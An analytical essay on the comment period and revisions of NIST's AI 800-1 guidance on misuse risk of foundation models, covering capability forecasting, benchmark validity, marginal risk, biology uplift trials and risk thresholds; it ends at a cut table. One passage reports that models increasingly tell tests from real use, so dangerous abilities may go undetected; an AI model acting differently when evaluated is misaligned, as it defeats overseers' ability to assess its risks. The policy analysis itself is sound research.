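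The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, suggested that the Institute treat predictable risks, such as those in drug development, differently from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The idea is presumably that anyone can foresee that a model for designing medicines might also design poisons, while the danger of a chatbot depends on who is using it and why. The AI Alliance made a similar point about summarizing text, which is harmless when the text is a restaurant's lunch menu and more sensitive when it is about threats from a terrorist organization.

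The distinction between predictable and unpredictable risks works better for tasks than for whole models. A dual-use foundation model is by definition broadly applicable, so it will usually be a chatbot or something similar, and the same chatbot may help with drug design. A developer can predict fairly well that a model trained on a lot of chemistry will answer chemistry questions, but much less well what people will do with its summaries. Where the distinction holds, developers could focus their forecasting on the predictable risks and rely on monitoring for the others.

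SIIA thought that how well developers can foresee misuse depends on a model's openness, architecture and training. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what users ask, but one that publishes the weights can't, so it has less evidence for forecasting misuse of its next model.

### What test scores can show

Practice 1.3 bases forecasts on the measured abilities of existing models, so the forecasts are unreliable if those measurements are inaccurate. Schuett and colleagues identified two ways the measurements can be misleading.

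A test lacks internal validity if a high score does not reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. Their example was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions meant to stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A model might do well on it only because its training data included the questions and answers. They also cited work in which models' scores on popular benchmarks shifted substantially when researchers changed the order of the answers.

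A test lacks external validity if the model has the ability being tested but that ability does not carry over to real-world use. For example, a model may be able to help with some step in making a weapon, but its users may fail to get that help or benefit from it. Schuett and colleagues recommended checking test results against post-release monitoring, threat modeling, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

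Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) was more concerned about scores that are too low. Testers often fail to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, a shortfall that Stanford HAI (2024) called an "elicitation gap". It cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum, and the typical change may be much smaller, but even a fifth of it could move a model across a safety limit. People also discover some elicitation methods only after a model's release, including the very effective one of having models reason step by step before answering.

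Stanford HAI advised treating test performance as a lower bound on what a model can do, and asked the Institute to allow for this in Practices 1.3 and 4.1. Elsewhere in its comment, it noted that a model's score may overstate its ability if the model saw the test questions in training. An inflated score is not a lower bound, so forecasters have to correct for both underestimates and overestimates without knowing the size of either.

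The Institute's second draft covers elicitation mostly in the practice on testing a finished model. Recommendation 4.1.4 is to maximize the model's performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, and recommendation 4.1.5 is to allow for any remaining gap between the testers' resources and an attacker's. Practice 1.1, on forecasting, has only a general reminder to consider how reliable and complete the tests of earlier models were. If those tests missed part of what an older model could do, the forecast for the new one starts from too low a baseline.

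The Institute also admitted a problem with deliberately easy tests. A low score is meant to be reassuring, because a model that can't do a simple task shouldn't be able to do a difficult and dangerous one. But the Institute noted in Appendix D that leading models often match human experts on such easy tasks in chemistry and biology. When a model passes an easy test, the developer learns very little and needs a harder one, which usually costs more.

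### Objective 1 in the second draft

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute put forecasting first, as Practice 1.1, "Anticipate model capabilities". Under this new practice, the developer looks for evidence from proxy models, which are models already in use that may have similar abilities to the planned one. The first draft had used the term in Practice 4.1, where a developer could test a finished model and a proxy side by side and, if they performed alike, rely on what was already known about the proxy. Using a proxy before training is harder because the developer doesn't yet have a model to compare with it.

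In the first draft, the Institute asked developers to base the forecast on a comparison of models' characteristics and measured abilities. It now also asks them to consider how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for real tasks, and how well its safeguards have held up. The Institute advised starting with widely used, well-studied proxies. It added that less similar models can also be informative, since a danger that already exists with a weaker model should be tested for early in a stronger one.

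Practice 1.2 covers threat profiles, which are more detailed than before. The developer sets out the sequence of tasks that leads to the harm and considers whether the model would help with each one. According to a footnote, one ability can need several profiles, because a criminal group and a government would use automated searches for software flaws differently. This partly addresses the Center for Data Innovation's comment, since the profile now includes much of the context that the risk depends on.

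Practice 1.3 has become a full risk assessment, covering both the likelihood of harm and its size. The Institute recommended using words as well as numbers where possible, as CDT and Data & Society had requested. They thought that figures alone could give "a false sense of precision". They also wanted developers to consult outside experts about ambiguous results, because employees have reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation. The Institute recommended using experts at several points in the second draft, but not for that reason.

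MIRI asked NIST to add a practice under which developers record their capability predictions and how accurate they turned out to be. Documentation item (b) of the new Practice 1.3 comes close, as it is a comparison of past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible". But it is about impact, and MIRI wanted to check predictions of capabilities. The first draft was arguably better on capabilities, since its Practice 1.3 listed both the estimates made before development and the measurements made afterwards, though it did not suggest comparing them.

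### A forecast from a proxy model

Imagine a company that plans a model slightly more capable than an already popular one, which it uses as a proxy. The company reads published test results and reports of misuse, which suggest that ransomware gangs use the proxy to write phishing emails and fix faulty code, saving 20% of the time they spend on each attack. The company then uses the planned model's size and training data to forecast that the model will save the gangs 30%.

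The company then writes a threat profile for a gang that must choose a target, break in, spread through the network, lock the files and negotiate a ransom. It expects its model to help with choosing, breaking in and negotiating. To estimate the effect, it can use the arithmetic of Appendix E, which assumes that only time limits the gang. With the proxy, each attack takes 80% of the original time, and with the new model it would take 70%. The gang could therefore carry out 0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14 times as many attacks as it can with the proxy. If the true saving turns out to be 40% instead of 30%, the figure is 1.33. That is a noticeable error, but the company's plans would probably still be adequate.

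A company might plan a model beyond anything that exists and forecast a saving of 80%. The gang could then carry out 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as many attacks as it can with today's models. If the true saving is 90%, it could carry out 8 times as many, so the same ten-point error makes the true figure double the estimate. Uncertainty also raises the average. If the company thinks savings of 70% and 90% are equally likely, the average is about 5.3 times as many attacks, rather than the 4 it would expect if it were sure of 80%. This argument differs from MIRI's but supports the same conclusion, at least for models that do most of an attacker's work.

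A company at the frontier has a further problem when an attack requires several steps. If an attack has five steps and the best existing model can manage only four, there may be almost no reported attacks of that kind, and the model used as a proxy will seem harmless. That is accurate evidence about the older model, but a new model that manages the fifth step could make the whole attack practical at once, so the lack of incidents is a poor guide to the new model's risk.

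The Institute seems to have recognized this limit. In section D.1.1, on chemical and biological weapons, it wrote that organizations can typically rely on simpler methods such as proxy comparisons, but need detailed threat profiles if a model may advance what malicious actors can do. Proxy models therefore work best for companies that follow others. Leading companies have to rely on expert judgment and testing during training, and the Institute's most useful advice for them is probably recommendation 1.1.7, which is to measure more often and plan for stronger safeguards when a forecast is uncertain.

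A company that builds a model after its rivals may still lack evidence of how people misuse such models. It can see misuse of its own service, but it depends on rivals to publish what they see on theirs. Open models may have no service to observe, and the AI Alliance warned that developers might have to search news reports and social media to learn of misuse.

### Forecasts and misuse since the second draft

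Forecasts of how people would misuse models have proved more accurate than forecasts of what models would be able to do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Later testing with the nonprofit SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. The experts were predicting progress across the whole field, which is harder than predicting one company's next model, but the error was more than five years.

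Some developers have responded to such uncertainty with a less drastic version of what MIRI recommended, releasing their models with stricter safeguards instead of halting. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

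Developers' threat reports are the main public evidence about actual misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. OpenAI reported that October that the attackers it had caught were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. Both findings, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November, fit the Institute's account of automation in Appendix E. The reports are less useful for judging the accuracy of forecasts. They cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to describe, and they seldom include the company's predictions from before release, which MIRI wanted to compare with what happened later.

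The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability even with a well-designed test. Uplift studies measure what people achieve with a model's help, so they depend less on test questions. However, NIST's guidance on running them was still a draft in November 2026.

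## Whether risk should be measured against what already exists

Several commenters wanted the Institute to extend the comparison that uplift studies make, with a model and without it, to the whole of AI 800-1. Developers would then manage only the risk that their models add, which researchers call marginal risk:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it*

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them.

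Subtracting the risk that already exists can greatly change the estimate. In an invented example, scammers steal $100 million a year. After a new model comes out, the total rises to $105 million, including $60 million from frauds that used the model. Counting all misuse would give a figure of $60 million, but the marginal risk is only $5 million, because the scammers would have stolen the other $55 million anyway.

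The case for measuring marginal risk is that the developer could have prevented only $5 million in harm by withholding the model. The difficulty is that the baseline, the world without that model, changes whenever someone else releases one.

### A framework for open models

The commenters took the idea mainly from work on open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) examines how much such models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

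*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their six-step framework. For example, a criminal gang might use an open model to find flaws in companies' software.

1. *Specify the threat.* The analyst states who would attack whom, and how.
2. *Analyze the existing risk without open models.* Gangs already look for flaws by hand and with automatic scanning tools.
3. *Analyze the existing defenses.* Companies scan their own programs and pay outsiders to report flaws.
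4. *Present evidence of the marginal risk.* The analyst estimates how many more flaws the gang would find with the model than with the tools it already has.
5. *Analyze how hard it is to defend against that added risk.* Companies might use the same model to find the flaws before the gang does.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One assumption might be that companies repair flaws soon after finding them.

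Step 5 matters because the subtraction should use the harm that remains after defenders respond. If a model doubles the number of flaws a gang can find, the harm it adds may be small or large depending on how quickly companies can repair them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought this explained why experts disagreed so much, since the studies covered different steps of the framework and relied on different assumptions. They concluded that the research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models. People who oppose restrictions sometimes treat this as a finding that the risk is low, which is a stronger claim.

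In a few cases, the authors did think the marginal risk was low. For the automated detection of software flaws, they based this view on experience with earlier digital tools. That experience is a good guide only while models resemble those tools, and the espionage campaign run by AI agents that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved much more than scanning for flaws. The authors had already written that the risk would change as models and society's defenses did.

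### The NTIA report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, adopted the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It published this report on July 30, 2024, four days after NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1. Biden's order had called for a report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, and NTIA counted a benefit or risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

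- it is larger for open-weight models than for closed ones;
- it is larger for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models and for technology such as search engines;
- it comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that anyone can already download.

NTIA wrote that commenters on its own inquiry generally supported this approach, and it quoted 17 of them. They included Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but also groups with no models to release, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These supporters did not all reach the same conclusions. The data company Databricks thought the benefits of open models clearly outweighed their marginal risks, while a working group on AI policy mainly wanted the government to fund more research.

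NTIA found the three conditions hard to assess on current evidence and, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult". Most research concerns models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

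The first condition makes NTIA's version of marginal risk a poor fit for AI 800-1. Suppose a company's model would double the risk of a biological attack whether the company published the weights or kept them on its own servers. NTIA would not count that risk as marginal, because openness makes no difference to it. This is sensible for deciding whether to regulate open models more strictly than closed ones. But NIST was asking how a developer should manage the risks of its model, open or closed, and to do that the developer needs to know about the doubling.

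### What the commenters asked for

The AI Alliance made the most direct request in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft*, asking NIST to "explicitly align" its guidelines with the marginal risk standard that NTIA and independent experts used, so that safeguards would be proportionate to the risk a model added. The Alliance also wanted NIST and NTIA to be consistent because they belong to the same department.

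The Alliance's main example was recommendation 5.2.1 in the first draft, on implementing safeguards against misuse. The Alliance complained that NIST "mandates" these safeguards without adequately weighing benefits or considering marginal risk. The complaint was unfair, because the guidance is voluntary, the title of Practice 5.2 calls for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk", and recommendation 2.1.3 is to weigh a model's potential benefits against its risks.

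The Alliance also cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. But the Forum had advised only that evaluators should "in many cases" consider measuring marginal risk.

Like the Alliance, SIIA quoted the statement in NTIA's report that marginal risk helps to avoid rules for open models that are unduly stricter than those for comparable systems. It connected the idea to degrees of openness. A developer can let people use a model on its website, let them adapt it through an online service, publish the weights, or publish the training data as well, and each step may add a different amount of risk. SIIA also mentioned companies "already complying with existing marginal risk standards". This overstates how settled the method was, because NTIA had set out conditions for calling a risk marginal but no procedure for measuring it.

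Two of the framework's lead authors signed comments that made this request, Sayash Kapoor for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy and Rishi Bommasani for Stanford HAI. The other two requests came from trade groups that relied on NTIA, which had cited Kapoor and Bommasani's paper, so the four requests are not fully independent.

The Princeton researchers acknowledged that the Institute already suggested comparing a new model with existing ones, but they thought Objective 5, on release decisions, should focus on marginal risk. The baseline would include search engines, Wikipedia and models already released. It would also include what attackers could achieve by turning those models into agents or running them for longer, which raises the baseline and so lowers the marginal risk of the next model. If that risk was low, the researchers wanted developers to consider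 alternatives to delaying or halting the release, such as working with the social media platforms or software maintainers that an attacker would target. They also wanted developers to update their assessments regularly as others released more capable open models.

A fair comparison between an older model and a new one gives both the same tools and extra computing time, because an attacker can give these to either model. A developer that compares a heavily assisted old model with a new one straight out of training will underestimate how much risk the new one adds.

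Stanford HAI asked the Institute to affirm that its guidelines should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. NTIA observed that such evidence may arrive only after release, which makes the standard demanding, particularly since nobody can recall published weights. MIRI, which saw uncertainty as a reason for caution, would have put the burden on the developer. Both sides could agree to measure marginal risk and still disagree about what to do while that risk is unknown.

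### What the Institute changed

The first draft already included this comparison without using the term. In recommendation 1.2.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers estimate how much more help an attacker would get from a model than from anything else the attacker could use, including digital tools and other AI models. It cited Kapoor and colleagues in an endnote.

However, the comparison covered only how much a model would help with an attack. Recommendation 1.2.2 asked developers to estimate how often people might try to misuse the model, but not how often they would try the same thing without it. The practices for Objective 5 did not mention a baseline. The Princeton researchers were therefore right that the comparison did not clearly extend to the decision to release.

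In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute added marginal risk to Section 2, which covers scope. The document now "applies to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". An endnote to this sentence cites NTIA's report and Kapoor and colleagues' paper. NIST said it had "further clarified the importance" of marginal risk, which is a fair description because Practice 1.2 already addressed it.

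Under Recommendation 1.3.2 of the second draft, developers should account for tools that attackers already have, "such as existing models", and assess marginal risk relative to that baseline. Under 1.3.5, they should also account for existing obstacles, such as limits on access to physical materials, and for how well society can defend itself. Together these recommendations resemble steps 2 to 4 of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. Recommendation 1.3.8, on recognizing uncertainty, resembles step 6.

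Appendix D adds that the "counterfactual effect" of a model varies among attackers. Professional laboratories can already synthesize known pathogens, so a model may add little to what a government can do but much more to what a novice can do. A developer therefore needs a separate baseline for each threat profile, because a single figure for marginal risk could hide a large increase for one group if the increases for the others are small.

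The Institute's changes match the commenters' requests fairly closely, but the guidance relies heavily on the sentence on scope to set the baseline. The glossary has no entry for marginal risk, and it defines misuse risk by the probability and size of harm, without a baseline. In Practice 5.3, developers base release decisions on "residual risk", the risk that remains after safeguards, and the Institute did not say there that they should first subtract what attackers could do anyway. Someone who turned directly to Objective 5 could easily miss that step and overstate the risk the model adds.

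The scope sentence also fits awkwardly with the current harms the same section covers, such as non-consensual intimate imagery. If a new general model makes such images no better or more cheaply than existing generators do, offenders gain little from it, and its marginal risk may be close to zero. Read literally, the guidance then recommends almost nothing to the model's developer.

### Ten releases that each add 10%

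The strongest objection to measuring marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every developer follows a rule that a model may add no more than 10% to the risk that exists when it is released. If ten models are released in turn and each adds exactly 10%, all ten comply, but the risk rises to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times its original level. Each increase is larger than the last because it is 10% of a higher total, so the tenth model alone adds about 24% of the original risk.

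If ten companies release the ten models, each can truthfully report that it added little risk. Alaga and Chen (2025) made this objection, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats their warning of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. The 2026 paper also lists the baselines that different developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, and their competitors' models. A company free to choose its baseline can pick the one that makes its model look safest.

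Some developers have written the moving baseline into their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's policy of considering only catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them in the same way with existing tools and resources. Once a rival releases a model that makes such an outcome possible, the outcome is no longer net new, and Meta's next model could make it somewhat easier to cause without falling under the policy.

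One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, the risk before the first release. In the example, the second model would then fail because it would bring the total risk to 21% above the baseline. If developers allowed a total increase of 50%, the first four models would pass and the fifth would fail, at 61%.

But a fixed baseline can block models for little benefit. If ten developers have already released models and an eleventh builds one that is no more dangerous, withholding it would prevent almost no harm, because attackers can use the others. It would also penalize the eleventh developer for risks the first ten created. This is the best argument for letting the baseline move, and it is a good one if the existing risk is permanent.

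The existing risk can sometimes fall, because a company that runs a closed model can improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. If another developer has meanwhile published the weights of an equally dangerous model, on the grounds that it added no risk, those steps can no longer reduce the risk in the same way. NTIA seems to have had a similar concern when it warned that measuring marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems exist.

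A cumulative review would avoid some of these problems. Developers would still compare each model with what already exists, but someone would also periodically add up the effects of all releases since a fixed date. A government agency could do this better than any one company, since companies see little of their rivals' misuse data. The review would not by itself stop any release, but it would show that their combined effect had grown.

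Developers can also update the baseline as defenses change, but they can't assume that defenses will keep up. In the example, society would have to remove about 9% of the risk between releases to keep the total constant. If it removed 5% each time, the risk after ten releases would be about 1.55 times its starting level, compared with 2.6 times if it removed none.

The Institute supports only the last of these remedies in the second draft. Recommendation 1.3.7 is to update risk estimates when changes in the wider world make people more or less vulnerable, and 1.3.6 is to update them as information about models' real effects arrives. The Institute did not suggest a fixed baseline or a cumulative review. Because it counts existing models in the baseline, risk could accumulate under its guidance as in the example. Updating may even hide the problem, because a developer who updates the baseline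 after every release will never see the total increase in risk.

### Measuring uplift in biology

Experiments could in principle replace some of these invented numbers with measured ones. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. Most of the public experiments concern biology.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton et al., 2024) describes an early and influential exercise by the research institute RAND. Twelve teams of three people played malicious groups planning a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans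 were. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. NIST cited the exercise in both drafts of its guidance.

With four teams in the internet-only group, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. It also ended at a written plan and tested models that are now several generations old, so its value today is mostly historical.

OpenAI ran a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points. Neither result was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

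Later models did better in this kind of test. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. This result was part of the evidence behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards for that model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

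A good written answer does not guarantee a successful experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In this randomized trial, which ran from June to August 2025, 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

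The results for individual tasks were more favorable to the models. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

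In Appendix D of the second draft, the Institute had advised that uplift studies need enough participants "to rule out concerning effect sizes". By that standard the trial was reassuring but not conclusive. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true difference between 9 percentage points lower with a model and 6 points higher. Models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial showing it. The Institute also recommended looking closely at the best performers, since a few unusually successful people may matter more than the average, but only about nine people in this trial finished, so there were few to study.

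Such trials measure one part of marginal risk, the change in people's chance of success at a task. The formula also requires the number of people who would try, their chance of getting through every other stage, and the harm they would do. If an attack had three stages like the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³ ≈ 2.7. If the attacker also had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, the overall probability would still be very small, though even a small probability of a pandemic can mean large expected harm. No trial with volunteers can show how many people would attempt an attack because a model made it look feasible.

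These trials also don't match the Institute's definition, because Recommendation 1.3.2 includes existing models in the baseline and the control groups had only the internet. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet, 15% with last year's model and 18% with a new one. A trial with an internet-only control group would measure an uplift of 8 percentage points, but the new model's marginal risk, as the second draft defines it, comes from only 3 of them. The larger figure is also valid, since it is what a fixed baseline would measure, and it would reveal a gradual accumulation of risk. A trial with three groups would give both figures but would require more participants.

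Laboratory trials are also slow relative to model development. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last participants finished, and developers had released stronger models by then. The trial is good evidence about what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but for a model planned for release in 2027, it mainly helps to establish the baseline.

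## Who sets the acceptable level of risk and when a release should stop

However a developer measures the risk its model adds, it has to decide how much is too much and what to do if the model exceeds that limit. In the first draft, the Institute let each developer choose its own limit but was fairly strict about what should happen when a model reached it. The Institute loosened both parts in the second draft.

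### The decision rule in the first draft

Practice 2.1 of the first draft is "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable." For each threat profile, the developer defines a risk threshold, stated as a probability and severity of harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers weigh a model's benefits against its risks, consider their legal obligations, and revise the thresholds as circumstances change, for instance if the expected benefits grow.

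The developer applies its thresholds at two points. Before building a more dangerous model, it estimates the risk that would arise if the model were stolen. Under recommendation 3.2.2, it should "adjust or halt further development" until that risk is within its thresholds. Later, under Practice 5.3, it should release the model only if misuse risk is "adequately managed", which according to Objective 5 means at least within the developer's own risk tolerance. Otherwise, it decides whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

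Suppose a company decides to let its planned model add at most $200 million a year to losses from ransomware. It expects the model to add $150 million if customers use it only through the company's own service, and $300 million if criminals get the weights. If the chance of theft is 10%, the expected loss from theft is $30 million, and development can continue. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is $240 million, and the company should improve its security first. The company can offer the finished model through its service but should not publish the weights. The $50 million between the $150 million estimate and the limit is what the Institute called a margin of safety, and it recommended a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain.

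Almost everything in this example depends on the $200 million figure. Another company could set the figure at $1 billion, publish the same model's weights, and follow the guidance just as closely.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) supported the rule, praising risk thresholds as one of the measures that reflected the latest research on AI safety. But researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI doubted the estimates, MIRI objected to developers choosing their own limits, and SIIA worried about how others would interpret the rule.

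### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Schuett and colleagues thought it sensible for developers to set risk thresholds, but not to let those thresholds determine whether a model is released, because the risk estimates compared with them are too unreliable. If the company in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure behind its $150 million estimate could be anywhere from $50 million to $450 million. The $200 million limit falls within that range, so the estimate gives little indication of whether the risk exceeds it.

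The Institute's only cited source for setting thresholds, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), had already argued against using them in this way. Some of the researchers who raised the objection had co-written the paper.

They proposed that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it has a given capability. A developer might decide, for example, that if a model substantially helps novices with a certain laboratory technique, only verified scientists may use it for biology. The developer then tests the model and releases it only if it lacks the capability or the safeguards are in place. Such a rule is easier to check because an outsider can repeat the test.

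However, a test score is not a reason to set the limit at one level rather than another. Schuett and colleagues therefore reserved risk thresholds for the earlier step of setting capability thresholds. They listed four ways to choose the risk thresholds: adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, and looking at the risks people already accept.

A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the developer will accept an added chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that its model leads to a mass-casualty attack. It expects five groups a year to attempt one, each with a 0.01% chance of success without the model. The model can then raise each group's chance by at most 0.1% ÷ 5 = 0.02 percentage points, to 0.03%. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model triples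 an attacker's chance of success, and the developer can look for an effect of that size in an uplift study.

If 50 groups would make the attempt instead of five, the permitted increase is 0.002 percentage points. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by a factor of at most 1.2, an effect so small that an uplift study would probably miss it. So with capability thresholds, companies still have to make the unreliable estimates, but they make them earlier, when no finished product is waiting for release and outsiders have time to challenge the assumptions. This is an advantage, though a smaller one than avoiding the estimates altogether.

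Schuett and colleagues also asked the Institute to recommend that developers of the most capable models write two documents. One is a safety framework, a company's written policy for keeping the risks of its models acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, and 13 other developers had signaled that they would publish theirs by February 2025 under commitments made at an international summit in Seoul.

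The other is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Regulators and companies have long used safety cases in nuclear energy and aviation. A safety case requires a developer to explain why its results are good enough, not just report that it completed each practice on a list. Schuett and colleagues thought this would expose gaps and unjustified assumptions. They suggested adding to recommendation 5.3.1 that developers release their most capable models only after a safety case has passed internal review, with outside input where appropriate. Developers would also publish a version that states what would invalidate the argument, so companies building on the model would know when they could no longer rely on it.

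The first safety cases could be short. The developer would argue that any model below its capability thresholds is safe enough, and then that this particular model is below them. The second claim depends on tests, which can miss abilities. But even perfect tests would not make the safety case sound if the developer had set the thresholds too high.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

MIRI's *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) objects to the phrase "organization's risk thresholds". It argues that independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticize the thresholds, and that ideally qualified third parties should set or approve them. One reason to agree is that a developer earns the revenue from a release while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. The draft's advice to revise thresholds when expected benefits increase makes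 this conflict of interest worse, since a company may become more optimistic about a model's benefits just as it is preparing to sell it.

The first draft partly met MIRI's minimum request. The Institute listed the thresholds as documentation for Practice 2.1, which developers could show to the public or to selected outsiders. Third-party approval would have been harder to arrange. MIRI did not name anyone who could give it, and an outside body would need access to confidential test results and some authority to refuse approval.

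MIRI also wanted numerical limits, perhaps borrowed from other dangerous industries. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model if there is more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that doing so "leads to the death of more than 1000 people". This is much clearer than "adequately managed", and two companies that adopted it would at least have the same limit. A developer would also need stricter limits for larger disasters, since this one allows the same probability for 1,001 deaths as for a global pandemic.

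MIRI conceded that nobody has a good method for determining whether a model exceeds such a limit. A hundred releases without such a disaster would be weak evidence that developers were keeping their promise. If each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 90%. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still about 37%.

Because of this, MIRI wanted an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks. It worried that developers would otherwise use "unprincipled arguments" to show that they were within their limits, and that this would become standard practice. It thought such arguments would be even less valid for misalignment than for misuse.

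MIRI also asked for "red lines" under Practice 2.1, meaning firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model crossed certain capability thresholds in specific tests. Although MIRI requested numerical risk limits, it also wanted capability thresholds and safety cases, as Schuett and colleagues did. They differed mainly on who should judge the safety case. Schuett and colleagues wanted the developer to review it, with outside input where appropriate, while MIRI wanted an independent assessment.

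A limit is of little use after release if the developer can't withdraw the model. MIRI therefore suggested a new practice under Objective 6: a protocol for quickly shutting down or removing public access to a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

### Zero harm and voluntary guidance that becomes law

In SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), Abbate and Lekas wrote that Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer to achieve. They acknowledged that a company's own risk tolerance is subjective, but predicted "an expectation that managing risk means reducing the possibility of harm to zero". They thought the problem would be worse for developers of open models, who have less control over how people use them.

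The first draft does not support that reading. A developer that identifies an unacceptable level of risk also accepts whatever risk lies below it, and the Institute stated that its practices could not guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. But SIIA was reasonably concerned about what other people would expect. After a serious attack, few people would be satisfied to hear that the harm was within the developer's tolerance. A company might hesitate to write down that it accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand deaths, because a jury could one day read it. A numerical limit like MIRI's would make it obvious that the permitted risk is not zero, but companies might be less willing to state such a limit honestly.

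Colorado's AI law, which SIIA cited when it warned that voluntary practices might become compulsory, gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance without making each practice compulsory. The law, passed in May 2024, is about AI systems that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an earlier voluntary document. Following that framework, or a comparable one, helps a company show that its risk management is reasonable and can form part of its defense if the state's attorney general sues. In August 2025, after complaints from industry, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

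A law that copied the first draft's rule could well have been too lenient. It would have barred developers from releasing models that exceed their own risk tolerance, and a developer could have complied easily by choosing a high tolerance. To prevent this, legislators would have to set the limit themselves, and they would then face the measurement problem that all three commenters described. California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires the largest companies to publish their own capability thresholds but does not set a limit itself.

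### What remains of the rule in the second draft

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute replaced the old Practice 2.1 with "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations to manage misuse risk." The developer now decides which mitigations each expected capability requires and gives evidence that they will be adequate. It no longer defines an unacceptable level of risk, and the word "threshold" does not appear in the draft.

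| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Comparison with the requests |
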